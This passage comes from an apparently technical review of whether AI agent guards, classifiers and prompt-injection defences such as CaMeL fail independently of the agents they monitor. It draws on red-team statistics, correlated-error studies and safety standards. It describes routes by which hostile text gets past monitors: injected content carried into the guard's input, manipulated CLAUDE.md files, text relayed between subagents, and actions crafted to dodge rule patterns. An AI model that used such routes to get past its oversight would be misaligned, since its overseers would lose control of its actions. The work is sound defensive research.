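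The Trajectory Labs test allows a rough estimate of coverage for Codex, because its agent failed more often. Of 720 attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 (19.03%) succeeded with full access and no review, and 42 (5.83%) succeeded with Auto-review, so the review setting cut successful attacks by roughly 69%. The remaining attacks did not necessarily succeed because hostile text fooled the reviewer. Auto-review checks only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox, a restricted area on the computer, so it never sees harm done inside the sandbox or through permitted tools. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

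A guard can recover some of the missing information by looking up facts itself, without reading the agent's tool results. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow a risky action if it lacked context about the user's environment. Auto mode now checks whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. The command may look the same in each case, but sending code to a public repository could expose a company's secrets. The classifier also receives a list of what has changed in the project before a command that might discard unsaved work.

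This works for the same reason that customers' electricity meters helped in Xia's simulated power grid, which is that an attacker could not alter them. A web page can mislead the agent into believing that a repository is private, but it can't change what the repository's host reports. The list of changes is less independent of the agent, because the agent has been editing the listed files.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the improved classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic had strengthened it mainly by adding facts about the repository and rules about handling data. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of this gain may come from the new rules rather than the extra facts. Fetching facts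 also can't answer every question of origin. For example, a host can report who owns job abc123, but not whether the user meant that job.

### What the guard and the agent still share

A guard that reads no web pages still reads the agent's proposed action, and an attacker may already have diverted the agent that wrote it. The action may include the text of an email or the name of a file, which can carry words from a hostile page into the guard's input. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the Chrome critic "directly". Anthropic likewise says that an injection that takes over the main agent has a chance of getting past the classifier too. The attacker's task is harder because the agent must produce an action that looks both safe and authorised, but the guard still depends on a description written by the agent it monitors.

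Project instructions are another shared input. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the classifier receives CLAUDE.md, a file in which a project's developers leave instructions for the agent. This helps the classifier recognise what is normal for the project, but anyone who can change the file can influence both the agent and the classifier. Claude Code is more cautious with settings. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it ignores a project's own settings file if that file would switch on auto mode.

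The clearest problem arises when one agent gives work to another. In many products, a main agent splits up a task and sends the parts to subagents, which receive its instructions in place of the user's message. Anthropic points out that every task then looks fully authorised to the classifier watching the subagent, even if the user never asked for it.

Sharma and colleagues noticed how much this position matters while testing auto mode. They needed Claude to propose particular tool calls so they could record the classifier's verdicts. When they put their instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, so they moved it to the system instructions. Auto mode should mostly allow what a user explicitly requests, but this gives a great deal of authority to any text that reaches the classifier as a user message.

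Anthropic addresses this by checking the task when the main agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's real request. A second check reviews the subagent's actions before its results return to the main agent, since hostile content may have diverted the subagent while it worked. If this check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning added.

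### Planning before reading

Another approach changes the agent so that the part that chooses actions never reads hostile text. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and a second, quarantined model reads untrusted content but can't use tools. CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, turned the idea into a working system. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, and the quarantined model only extracts values from files and pages.

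For the rent task, the program might read the notice, ask the quarantined model for the new amount, find the rent order and update it. The text planted in the notice can't add a second payment, because the planning model finished the program before anything opened the notice. At worst, the text can make the quarantined model return a false amount.

CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and who may read it. The interpreter attaches this record to the value and checks it against fixed rules before each tool call. Auto mode's classifier lacks this information about origin, and CaMeL obtains it without asking a language model to judge the hostile text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) classifies CaMeL as a way of building an agent, not monitoring one, but the interpreter still acts as a monitor because it can block a call.

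The tracking matters because a fixed plan doesn't protect the data that flows through it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) presents a computer-checked analysis of such agents. An injection can't add a call to the plan, but without tracking, private notes can still end up in a reply that the agent was already going to send.

Sharma and colleagues compared CaMeL and auto mode on AgentDojo by testing each on many calls an agent could have made. They weighted unnecessary calls by their potential harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5.

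| | CaMeL | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm | 9% | 30% |
| Attacks whose necessary calls it would allow | 16 of 609 | 74 of 581 |
| Legitimate calls refused, on the same 316 calls | 32% | 1% to 3% |
| Tasks completed without the defence | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| Tasks completed with the defence | 64.9% | 89.0% |

CaMeL leaves much less open to an attacker, partly because it also refuses legitimate work. It refused the correct rent update to 1,200, probably because the new amount came from a file that an outsider could have written. The comparison is a little unfair to auto mode, which tries to block only dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. Neither row of attack figures measures coverage, because the calls came from the test rather than from an agent that had failed.

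CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't hold when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) connected several agents that each ran CaMeL and showed that planted text could still take control. One agent correctly treated the text as data, but then included it in its instruction to the next agent, whose planning model read it as a request from the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, that connecting agents this way always allows such an attack if any tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool result.

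They tested this with five models and 949 attack attempts per model. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any protection, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark can't show how much CaMeL would help the strongest models against better attacks. In a separate test on ordinary tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

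An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to divide, because it normally looks at the screen before each step. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a program with branches for what might appear on the screen, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The design retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting the best of five attempts.

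Hostile content could not add an action, but it could still influence which branch the program took. If it caused the quarantined model to misreport what was on the screen, the agent could go to the wrong website. Foerster and colleagues added another model to check these reports against the screenshot, but some attacks worked against both models. The checker had to use the same screen as the model it was checking, so it was exposed to the hostile content, unlike the planning model.

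### Detectors that must read the hostile text

A prompt-injection detector has the same difficulty, because it has to judge the hostile text itself. In Claude Code, a detector scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to divert the agent. Chrome runs a detector on every page its agent reads and can block actions based on content the detector flags, though Parker concedes that the detector can't catch everything.

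A detector that reads the hostile text can still be useful. It can find planted instructions before the agent acts on them, when a guard that reads only actions has nothing to check. Its output is also limited, so a detector misled by the text may fail to raise an alarm, but it can't make a payment or send a file. It may also raise false alarms, for example on a security manual that quotes a planted instruction.

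It is harder to tell whether the detector fails on the same text as the agent. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injections largely by recognising patterns from known attacks, rather than by tracking who wrote the text. If a detector also learned from known attacks, an unfamiliar attack could get past both the detector and the agent. Anthropic argues that its detector and its action classifier reinforce each other, because an attack has to defeat both and the classifier never reads the original text. This is plausible, but published descriptions of the detector don't include how many of the injections that divert Claude it catches, so outsiders can't calculate how much protection the combination adds.

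A monitor could also divide its work between roles, as CaMeL does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor in which one role reads the untrusted content and another decides whether to raise the alarm. The deciding role could then use some evidence from a hostile page without reading it. But it would depend on the reading role's report, which hostile text can distort, as it distorted the screen descriptions in Foerster and colleagues' tests. The benchmark's developers built this monitor but left it out of their main comparison.

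## Guard models trained like the models they guard

Keeping hostile text away from a guard does not help if the guard misjudges an ordinary action for the same reason as the agent. Using a guard from another developer may not prevent this. The two models would have different weights and run on different servers, but both may have learned what a dangerous action looks like from much the same text.

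### How separate developers end up with similar models

A large language model first learns to predict text, and the major developers take much of that text from the public web. Suppose many online tutorials recommend fixing a permission error by letting anyone change every file in a folder. An agent trained on those tutorials may do the same, and a guard trained on them may treat it as routine. Similarly, if there is hardly any public text about a company's payment software, neither model will have learned which of the software's commands are irreversible.

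Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Different developers may use the same public datasets, similar guidelines for human raters, or text that other models wrote. Some models also seem to be more closely related than their names suggest. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the test questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related.

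Shared training is a reason to expect shared errors, but it doesn't guarantee them. A guard usually gets some training that a chatbot does not, such as labelled examples of attacks, and two models can learn different things from the same text. How often they make the same errors has to be measured.

### What comparisons of many models show

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. On the second they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

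They then estimated how much this agreement rises when two models have something in common. The last row combines three of their estimates.

| What the two models have in common | First leaderboard, percentage points | Second leaderboard, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not recorded |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

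On the second leaderboard, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer in predicting whether two models would make the same errors. By these estimates, when both models got a question wrong, two strong models from different developers would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, and two average models from one developer about 62%. An operator who buys the best available guard to watch the best available agent may therefore get two models with unusually similar errors.

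There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, some of the questions that all the best models get "wrong" may have a faulty answer key, which would inflate the agreement between accurate models. Second, a guard that can only allow or block has just one way to miss, so the relevant figure is how often its misses coincide with the agent's failures. Kim and colleagues' measure can't show this because it includes only questions that both models got wrong.

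Experiments with judges come closer to the relation between a monitor and the system it watches. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. They measured the similarity of two models on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, using

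similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for how accurate the judged model really was, the correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

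A judge with no reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept errors it would have made itself. A monitor with this tendency misses failures that resemble its own. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes judges to give higher marks to models like themselves, since nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is.

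Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that similarity rises with accuracy. The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. A Falcon model and a Llama model, for example, had a similarity of 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it, perhaps because their developers used similar instruction data. Goel and colleagues suspect that architecture matters less than training, but their few examples don't establish this, because a Falcon model with a different architecture was less than half as similar to Llama as the standard Falcon model was.

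Forecasting gives a higher figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of two models correlated at 0.77 on average, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so two models' errors on the same event share the same outcome. If half the events happened and two forecasters picked unrelated numbers around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would still correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of dependence. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

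Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether a panel of judges from several developers can compensate for this. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

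k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The majority verdict of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. Judges from the same developer were only slightly more alike than judges from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Many of the items are ambiguous, and Kohli counts a verdict as an error whenever it differs from the human majority. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

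Since a developer's name is a poor guide, an operator might want to measure difference directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this with a compression program, using 38 models and about 190,000 of their answers to open-ended prompts. If the program can shorten one answer by reusing patterns from another, the two share structure. With C for compressed length, the distance between answers x and y is

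(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance between them is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of each answer shuffled, and subtracted the part of the distance that the shuffled versions explained. The remainder depends on the order of the text, not just on which characters it contains.

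They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of test questions. In all ten, pairs that were further apart did so less often. The average rank correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216, after adjusting for ability and for differences in meaning. The chance-corrected rate of shared errors was 48% lower for the most different pairs than for the most similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers, by themselves, predicted almost nothing. The method is attractive for choosing a guard because it needs neither access to a model's weights nor a collection of its failures. However, the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether models chosen this way catch more of each other's mistakes.

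### Four judges and a set of rules

All of these comparisons use exam questions, forecasts or sentence pairs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to testing a working guardrail. It uses 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as commands that delete data or expose passwords. Of these, 560 are labeled as actions a guard should block, 379 as actions it should allow, and 180 as actions that deserve a warning. Yang left the warning group out of the count of misses.

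Four of the guards were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each received the text of the proposed action, but not the conversation that led to it. The fifth guard was a rule layer that flagged an action if it matched any of 174 text patterns, without using a language model to decide.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both would have missed about six of the same actions (1.1%), but both missed 29 (5.2%). The rule layer was less accurate than either judge and missed 75 (13.4%), but it and Opus both missed only seven of the same actions (1.3%), close to the eight expected if their misses were independent.

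The difference is clearer when one guard acts as a backup for the other. Opus caught 30 of the 59 dangerous actions that Haiku missed, or 51%, compared with 89% of dangerous actions overall. The rule layer caught 52 of the 59 that Opus missed, or 88%, about the same as its overall rate of 87%. Adding a second Claude judge still halved the number of dangerous actions that got through, but this was a much smaller reduction than its overall catch rate would suggest.

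### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln P(joint) / ln g

P(joint) is the rate at which all the guards miss the same input, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, which for two guards is √(p₁p₂). The formula gives the number of independent guards, each with miss rate g, that would together let through as much as the real combination does.

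Haiku and Opus each have a miss rate of 0.105, so g is also 0.105, and its logarithm is −2.25. Their joint miss rate is 0.0518, with a logarithm of −2.96. Dividing the second logarithm by the first gives n = 1.32, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. The same calculation gives 2.06 for the rule layer and Opus.

Two independent guards score 2. If two guards have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same actions, they score 1. With unequal rates the lowest possible score is somewhat higher, such as 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus, so Yang reports this floor beside every result. A score slightly above 2 means the guards missed fewer of the same actions than the product of their miss rates implies, which can easily happen by chance when the count is only seven.

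The results also depend on whether a judge's third possible verdict, referring an action to a person for review, counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Referral works only if someone is there to review the action. The figures so far count it as a catch, and the table shows the results both ways.

| Pair of guards | Missed by both, referral counts as a catch | Equivalent layers | Missed by both, referral counts as a miss | Equivalent layers |
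|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 | 53 | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |

Using a second judge from a different developer made little difference. With referrals counted as misses, pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored between 1.34 and 1.44, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. Even this small gap may be due to batch size, because GPT-5.5 judged actions in batches of 90 and the Claude models in batches of 10. Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions. Its pairs with the other four judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, and its pair with the rule layer scored 1.83.

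An operator who already runs all three Claude judges could add either GPT-5.5 or the rule layer. Together the three judges missed 32 dangerous actions. Adding GPT-5.5 reduced this to 19, and adding the rule layer reduced it to four. The choice matters much less if a person handles every referral, since the three judges then miss 26 and either addition leaves four or five.

### A different guard can still be a poor one

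The number of equivalent layers measures how little two guards' misses overlap, and ignores how many misses there are. With a person handling referrals, GPT-5.5 and Opus score only 1.40, but six dangerous actions get past both of them, compared with seven for the rule layer and Opus, which score 2.06. GPT-5.5 missed only eight by itself on the same count, so there were few misses for Opus to share.

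The rule layer's accuracy depended heavily on whether its authors had anticipated the kind of action. They had tuned the rules on the first of Yang's three collections. The second was new when they tested the rules on it, but whenever an action exposed a missing rule, they added the rule and kept the action in the collection. The rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two collections. The third covers cloud accounts, build systems and similar subjects that the rules did not target, and the rule layer missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. A guard that misses half of all dangerous actions catches only about half of those its partner misses, even if their misses are independent.

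Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses, but did not help the combination either, because the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught two or three of those that each group of three judges had missed. A guard's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to the combination, as Terrosi and colleagues also found when they retrained their simulated driver.

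Yang does not claim that the rule layer and the judges are independent. Before collecting most of the judges' verdicts again, Yang defined independence as the odds of one guard missing changing by less than a factor of two when the other misses. None of the four pairings of the rule layer with a judge met this standard, mostly because there were too few joint misses to estimate the factor precisely. For the rule layer and Haiku, the data are consistent with any factor from 0.56 to 2.32.

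Combining the three collections also makes the rule layer look more independent than it is. The rules did worst on the third collection, where Opus missed almost nothing, so the two had few chances to fail together. On the largest collection alone, pairs of rules and a judge scored about 1.7 to 1.8 and pairs of judges about 1.2 to 1.5, with overlapping uncertainty. The gap narrowed further on 558 risky commands written by another research team. Every guard missed most of those, and the rule pairs scored roughly midway between complete overlap and independence. The rule pairs still did better than the pairs of judges, as they did when Yang repeated the main test with fixed versions of the Claude models. In the first run, an older Opus that Yang hadn't requested answered 50 of the 112 batches.

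Nobody in these tests was trying to get past the guards. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and the rule layer then gives no protection. The attacker can also add text to the action to try to persuade the judge. A score near 2 on ordinary test cases therefore doesn't show that the guards would stop someone who searches for an action that both miss.

Also, people and language models wrote these actions as test cases, so they are not the mistakes of a particular agent. The experiment shows how much two guards overlap, but not whether a Claude judge is more likely to miss a Claude agent's mistakes. The marking experiment of Goel and colleagues is still the closer evidence on that question.

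### Hard cases or shared training

The two Claude judges may have missed the same actions because they learned from similar text, or because those actions are hard for any guard to recognise. Difficulty alone could cause shared misses, as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Yang tried to separate the two explanations by grouping the actions by difficulty. For each pair of judges, Yang measured an action's difficulty by the share of the other guards that missed it. If difficulty explained everything, the pair's misses would be independent within each group. Measured by the other two judges alone, difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the joint misses beyond those expected by chance, or 61.8% if referrals count as misses. Adding the rule layer to the measure lowered these figures to 31.8% and 48.1%. Yang could not tell from the data which figure was right, so the share explained by difficulty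 could be anywhere from about a third to almost two-thirds.

The range is wide because nobody has a measure of difficulty that is separate from the guards. If all the judges learned the same false idea, they all miss the same actions, and the calculation attributes those misses to difficulty instead of training. The rule layer has the opposite problem. Its misses carry little information about what a language model finds hard, so including them makes the measure less precise.

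Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this choice can matter. They took the leaderboard questions that Kim and colleagues used and allowed each question its own difficulty. Most of the apparent correlations between models shrank, and some turned slightly negative. But they had estimated the difficulty from the same models' answers. In a second experiment, they trained 40 models of one type to predict people's incomes. When they analysed these models alone, the errors seemed unrelated, because the calculation treated any case the models all got wrong as a hard one. When they added models of other types, which got some of those cases right, the correlation appeared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint errors.

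Results differ widely with other measures of difficulty. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that controlling for how easily each harmful behaviour could be elicited from the unprotected model removed 71% of the association between most of their jailbreak safeguards. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 human labellers, a measure that does not depend on any model. It explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But this does not show that shared training caused the rest, because a sentence that people find easy may be hard for language models for some reason unrelated to their training data.

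Experiments that control the training could help more than comparisons of finished products. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran one with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that copies of a single pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. Separate runs failed on noticeably different prompts, and they differed almost as much when trained on the same data as when trained on different data.

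The cause affects what an operator should add, though not how many dangerous actions a given pair of guards lets through. If shared training is responsible, a judge trained in an unusual way might catch many of the actions the pair misses. If the text of the action doesn't reveal the danger, another judge reading the same text will probably miss it too, and the guard needs another source of information.

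Yang's counts suggest that many of the shared misses were not hard in that sense. The rule layer caught 22 of the 26 dangerous actions that all three Claude judges missed, so the text of those 22 contained enough for a fixed pattern to match. The rule layer's result may partly reflect hindsight, since the authors had adjusted the rules to two of the three collections. GPT-5.5 caught 21 of the same 26, but it blocked only 13 and referred the other eight to a person.

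## How to test whether a separation is real

Yang could count the misses that two guards shared because both guards already existed and Yang had 1,119 labelled actions to run them on. An assessor often has to start earlier, with only design documents, and a good system may later fail too rarely to provide many misses to count. So it makes sense to look for shared causes of failure in the design documents first, and then measure the ones that could matter.

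### Tracing both components to their sources

A method developed for nuclear reactors suits an assessment done on paper. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) describes it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff considered software errors a credible way for several protection systems to fail at once. The assessor first divides the equipment into blocks, which are the smallest parts whose internal failures can credibly be assumed not to spread. A whole computer can be a block, but a program can't, because a defect in one small routine may corrupt everything else on the machine. Preckshot finds it hard to defend the argument, sometimes made by developers, that two programs on one computer are independent because the operating system keeps them apart, since this depends on how well the operating system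 does so.

Preckshot's blocks are pieces of equipment. For a learned system, the assessor also needs blocks for things that people made before the product went into service, such as training examples, labels, calibration settings and the specification. With that addition, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start at the monitor's output and follow every input back until it reaches the physical world, a person or a document. Do the same for the system.
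2. List every block that appears in both traces. Add blocks that are separate but alike, such as two copies of one program, unless there is a documented reason to treat them as different.
3. For each entry, name a single event that would make it fail, along with all its copies. Assume that its outputs then take the most harmful credible values.
4. Follow these values downstream, assuming that every other block works exactly as designed.
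5. Keep the entry if the system would then do something dangerous and the monitor would not stop it.
6. Decide what to fix only after finishing the list.

The warehouse robot's stop function has its own laser scanner and safety controller. Its trace leads from the brakes to the controller, and then to the scanner, the battery, the specification and a wheel sensor that measures speed. The planner's trace goes through the cameras and the perception model, but it also reaches the battery, the specification and the wheel sensor, so these three are on the list of shared dependencies.

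The battery comes off the list because the robot stops if it fails, but the wheel sensor stays. Suppose a technician fits a wheel that is 25% larger and forgets to change the setting. The robot then travels at 1.5 metres per second while the sensor reports 1.2 to both the planner and the controller. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the robot needs 56% more room to stop than the controller allows. The specification also stays on the list if it doesn't cover drops in the floor, because a new loading dock could add one to the warehouse.

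The list is more useful when each entry names an event that an engineer can prevent, detect or test, such as "a technician fits the wrong wheel". An entry like "both use the wheel sensor" is less useful because it is also true of many safe robots.

Preckshot also requires failures to travel only one way, from a block to the blocks that use its output. If a later component can alter an earlier one's output, the assessor must merge the two into one block. This rule is useful for language-model agents, where a guard may read a project's instruction file as separate evidence of what the user wants. If the agent can edit that file, the file and the agent are one block.

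### What common separations remove

The table assumes that the system and the monitor share everything except the part named in the first column.

| Separation | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another process on the same computer | Crashes and memory errors in the other program, if the operating system contains them | Operating system, processor, power, all inputs, the design |
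| Another prompt for the same model | Mistakes in the system's own instructions | Model weights, training, any hostile text that both read |
| Another model from the same vendor | Quirks of one set of weights | Training data, the vendor's guidelines, context |
| Another vendor | One vendor's training procedure and outages | Public training text, possibly a common base model, context |
| Another type of sensor | Dependence on one physical effect | Dirt, mounting, calibration, power, the definition of a hazard |
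| Another author of the training data | One author's gaps and labelling mistakes | The specification, common sources, cases that are hard for everyone |
| A fixed rule instead of a learned model | Learned errors, and persuasion by text | The rule's input, the specification, hazards that nobody wrote down |

A second separation helps most when it removes a shared dependency that the first one leaves. If an agent and another vendor's guard both read a hostile web page, adding a third vendor's guard that reads the same page leaves all three exposed to its text. A fixed rule that allows payments only to approved accounts doesn't depend on the page, although someone still has to keep an attacker's account off the approved list.

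Preckshot also warns that bringing in an organisation with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee basic errors along with diversity.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies it to a monitor that guards a learned component. There must be "sufficient independence" between the two, so engineers must analyse common-cause failures and cascading failures (where one component's failure makes the other fail) and remove the causes. They can then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, but the monitor must meet the full safety requirement in its place. Much of the safety case then depends on whether the two are really independent.

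ISO 26262, the car-industry standard, distinguishes "freedom from interference" from "independence". According to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, which explains the 2011 edition, freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between two components violates a safety goal. Independence also rules out common-cause failures. A supplier can therefore demonstrate freedom from interference by showing that a crash in the planner can't disable the monitor, even if the same snow blinds both. *Independence and Non-interference* (2009) adds that independence is particularly necessary between a function and its own safety mechanism, such as a planner and its stop function.

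Neither standard fully covers the kinds of sharing found in learned systems. IEC 61508-6 (IEC, 2010) provides a method for quantifying hardware-related common-cause failures only, so it gives no figure for two networks that learned from the same pictures. According to ISO, the part of ISO 26262 on dependent failures (ISO, 2018) does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a product works when nothing is broken. A perception network that mistakes a kneeling technician for a shelf isn't broken. Morikawa and Matsubara point to a companion standard, known as SOTIF, that treats such errors as performance limitations. The 2018 edition of the part on dependent failures is still current, but it has been due for revision since July 2024.

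Morikawa and Matsubara also suggest a way to do without a separate monitor. ISO 26262 requires no safety measures against three or more independent faults, and they believe that simultaneous errors in three or more redundant networks could count as such faults. To make the networks independent, they would use different inputs, or different models, training data and development teams. But image classifiers trained on separate pictures still made correlated errors, and nine language-model judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Developers should have to measure the networks' independence before using this argument.

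Nuclear regulators have more detailed terms for how two designs can differ. Preckshot distinguishes six kinds of diversity and ranks the ways of achieving each.

| Kind of diversity | Ranked most effective | Ranked least effective |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | A different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
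| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting control rods or adding boron | Different response times |
| People | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities, measured through different physical effects | The same quantity, measured by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and structure | Different programming languages |

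For equipment, Preckshot ranks two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above one design made by two manufacturers, and notes that two suppliers may buy the same circuit board and sell it under their own labels. Preckshot gives a low rank to using different programming languages. This is consistent with what Ron and colleagues found 32 years later, when coding agents repeated the same mistakes in Pascal, Python and Rust.

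Preckshot would readily accept an analogue device as diverse from a digital one. To count as diverse, two digital devices with different hardware from different manufacturers also need either different software or some difference in both function and signal. By that standard, two language models that read the same text for the same purpose would be diverse only if the models themselves differed, and having different vendors does not establish that they do.

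These rankings are engineering judgements, and nobody has turned them into reliable numbers. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to score a design's diversity. But the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) warns reviewers that this score has not been benchmarked and should not be the only justification for a design. The NRC considers most digital control systems too complex to test fully, and does not believe that traditional analysis can predict how likely a common-cause failure is. Reviewers instead assume that the failure happens and check whether the plant stays safe. They check for both missing and unnecessary safety actions, because a shared defect can cause either.

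Standards for AI are newer and less settled. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It covers supervision functions, redundancy and diversity, but it is meant to make developers aware of risks and methods and sets no requirements. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should go further. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. ISO/IEC registered the "Requirements" part as a project in May 2024. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. For road vehicles, ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, which includes a section on applying ISO 26262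 to the development of AI systems.

### Injecting faults upstream of both

Once a trace has found a shared cause, fault injection can measure how often it makes the monitor fail. The tester creates the fault at or before the point where the two traces meet, runs both components on the same inputs, and counts how often only the system fails, only the monitor fails, both fail, or neither fails. In a simulation, the monitor should record its verdict without intervening, so that the tester can see whether harm would have followed. The tester also needs runs without a fault to measure false alarms.

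The place where the tester injects the fault can decide the result. These invented figures are for the warehouse robot.

| Injected fault | Planner's dangerous failures | Monitor catches | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner ignores an object on its list | 200 | 198 | 99% |
| Mud covers the navigation camera | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Wheel sensor reports 20% too little speed to both | 200 | 30 | 15% |

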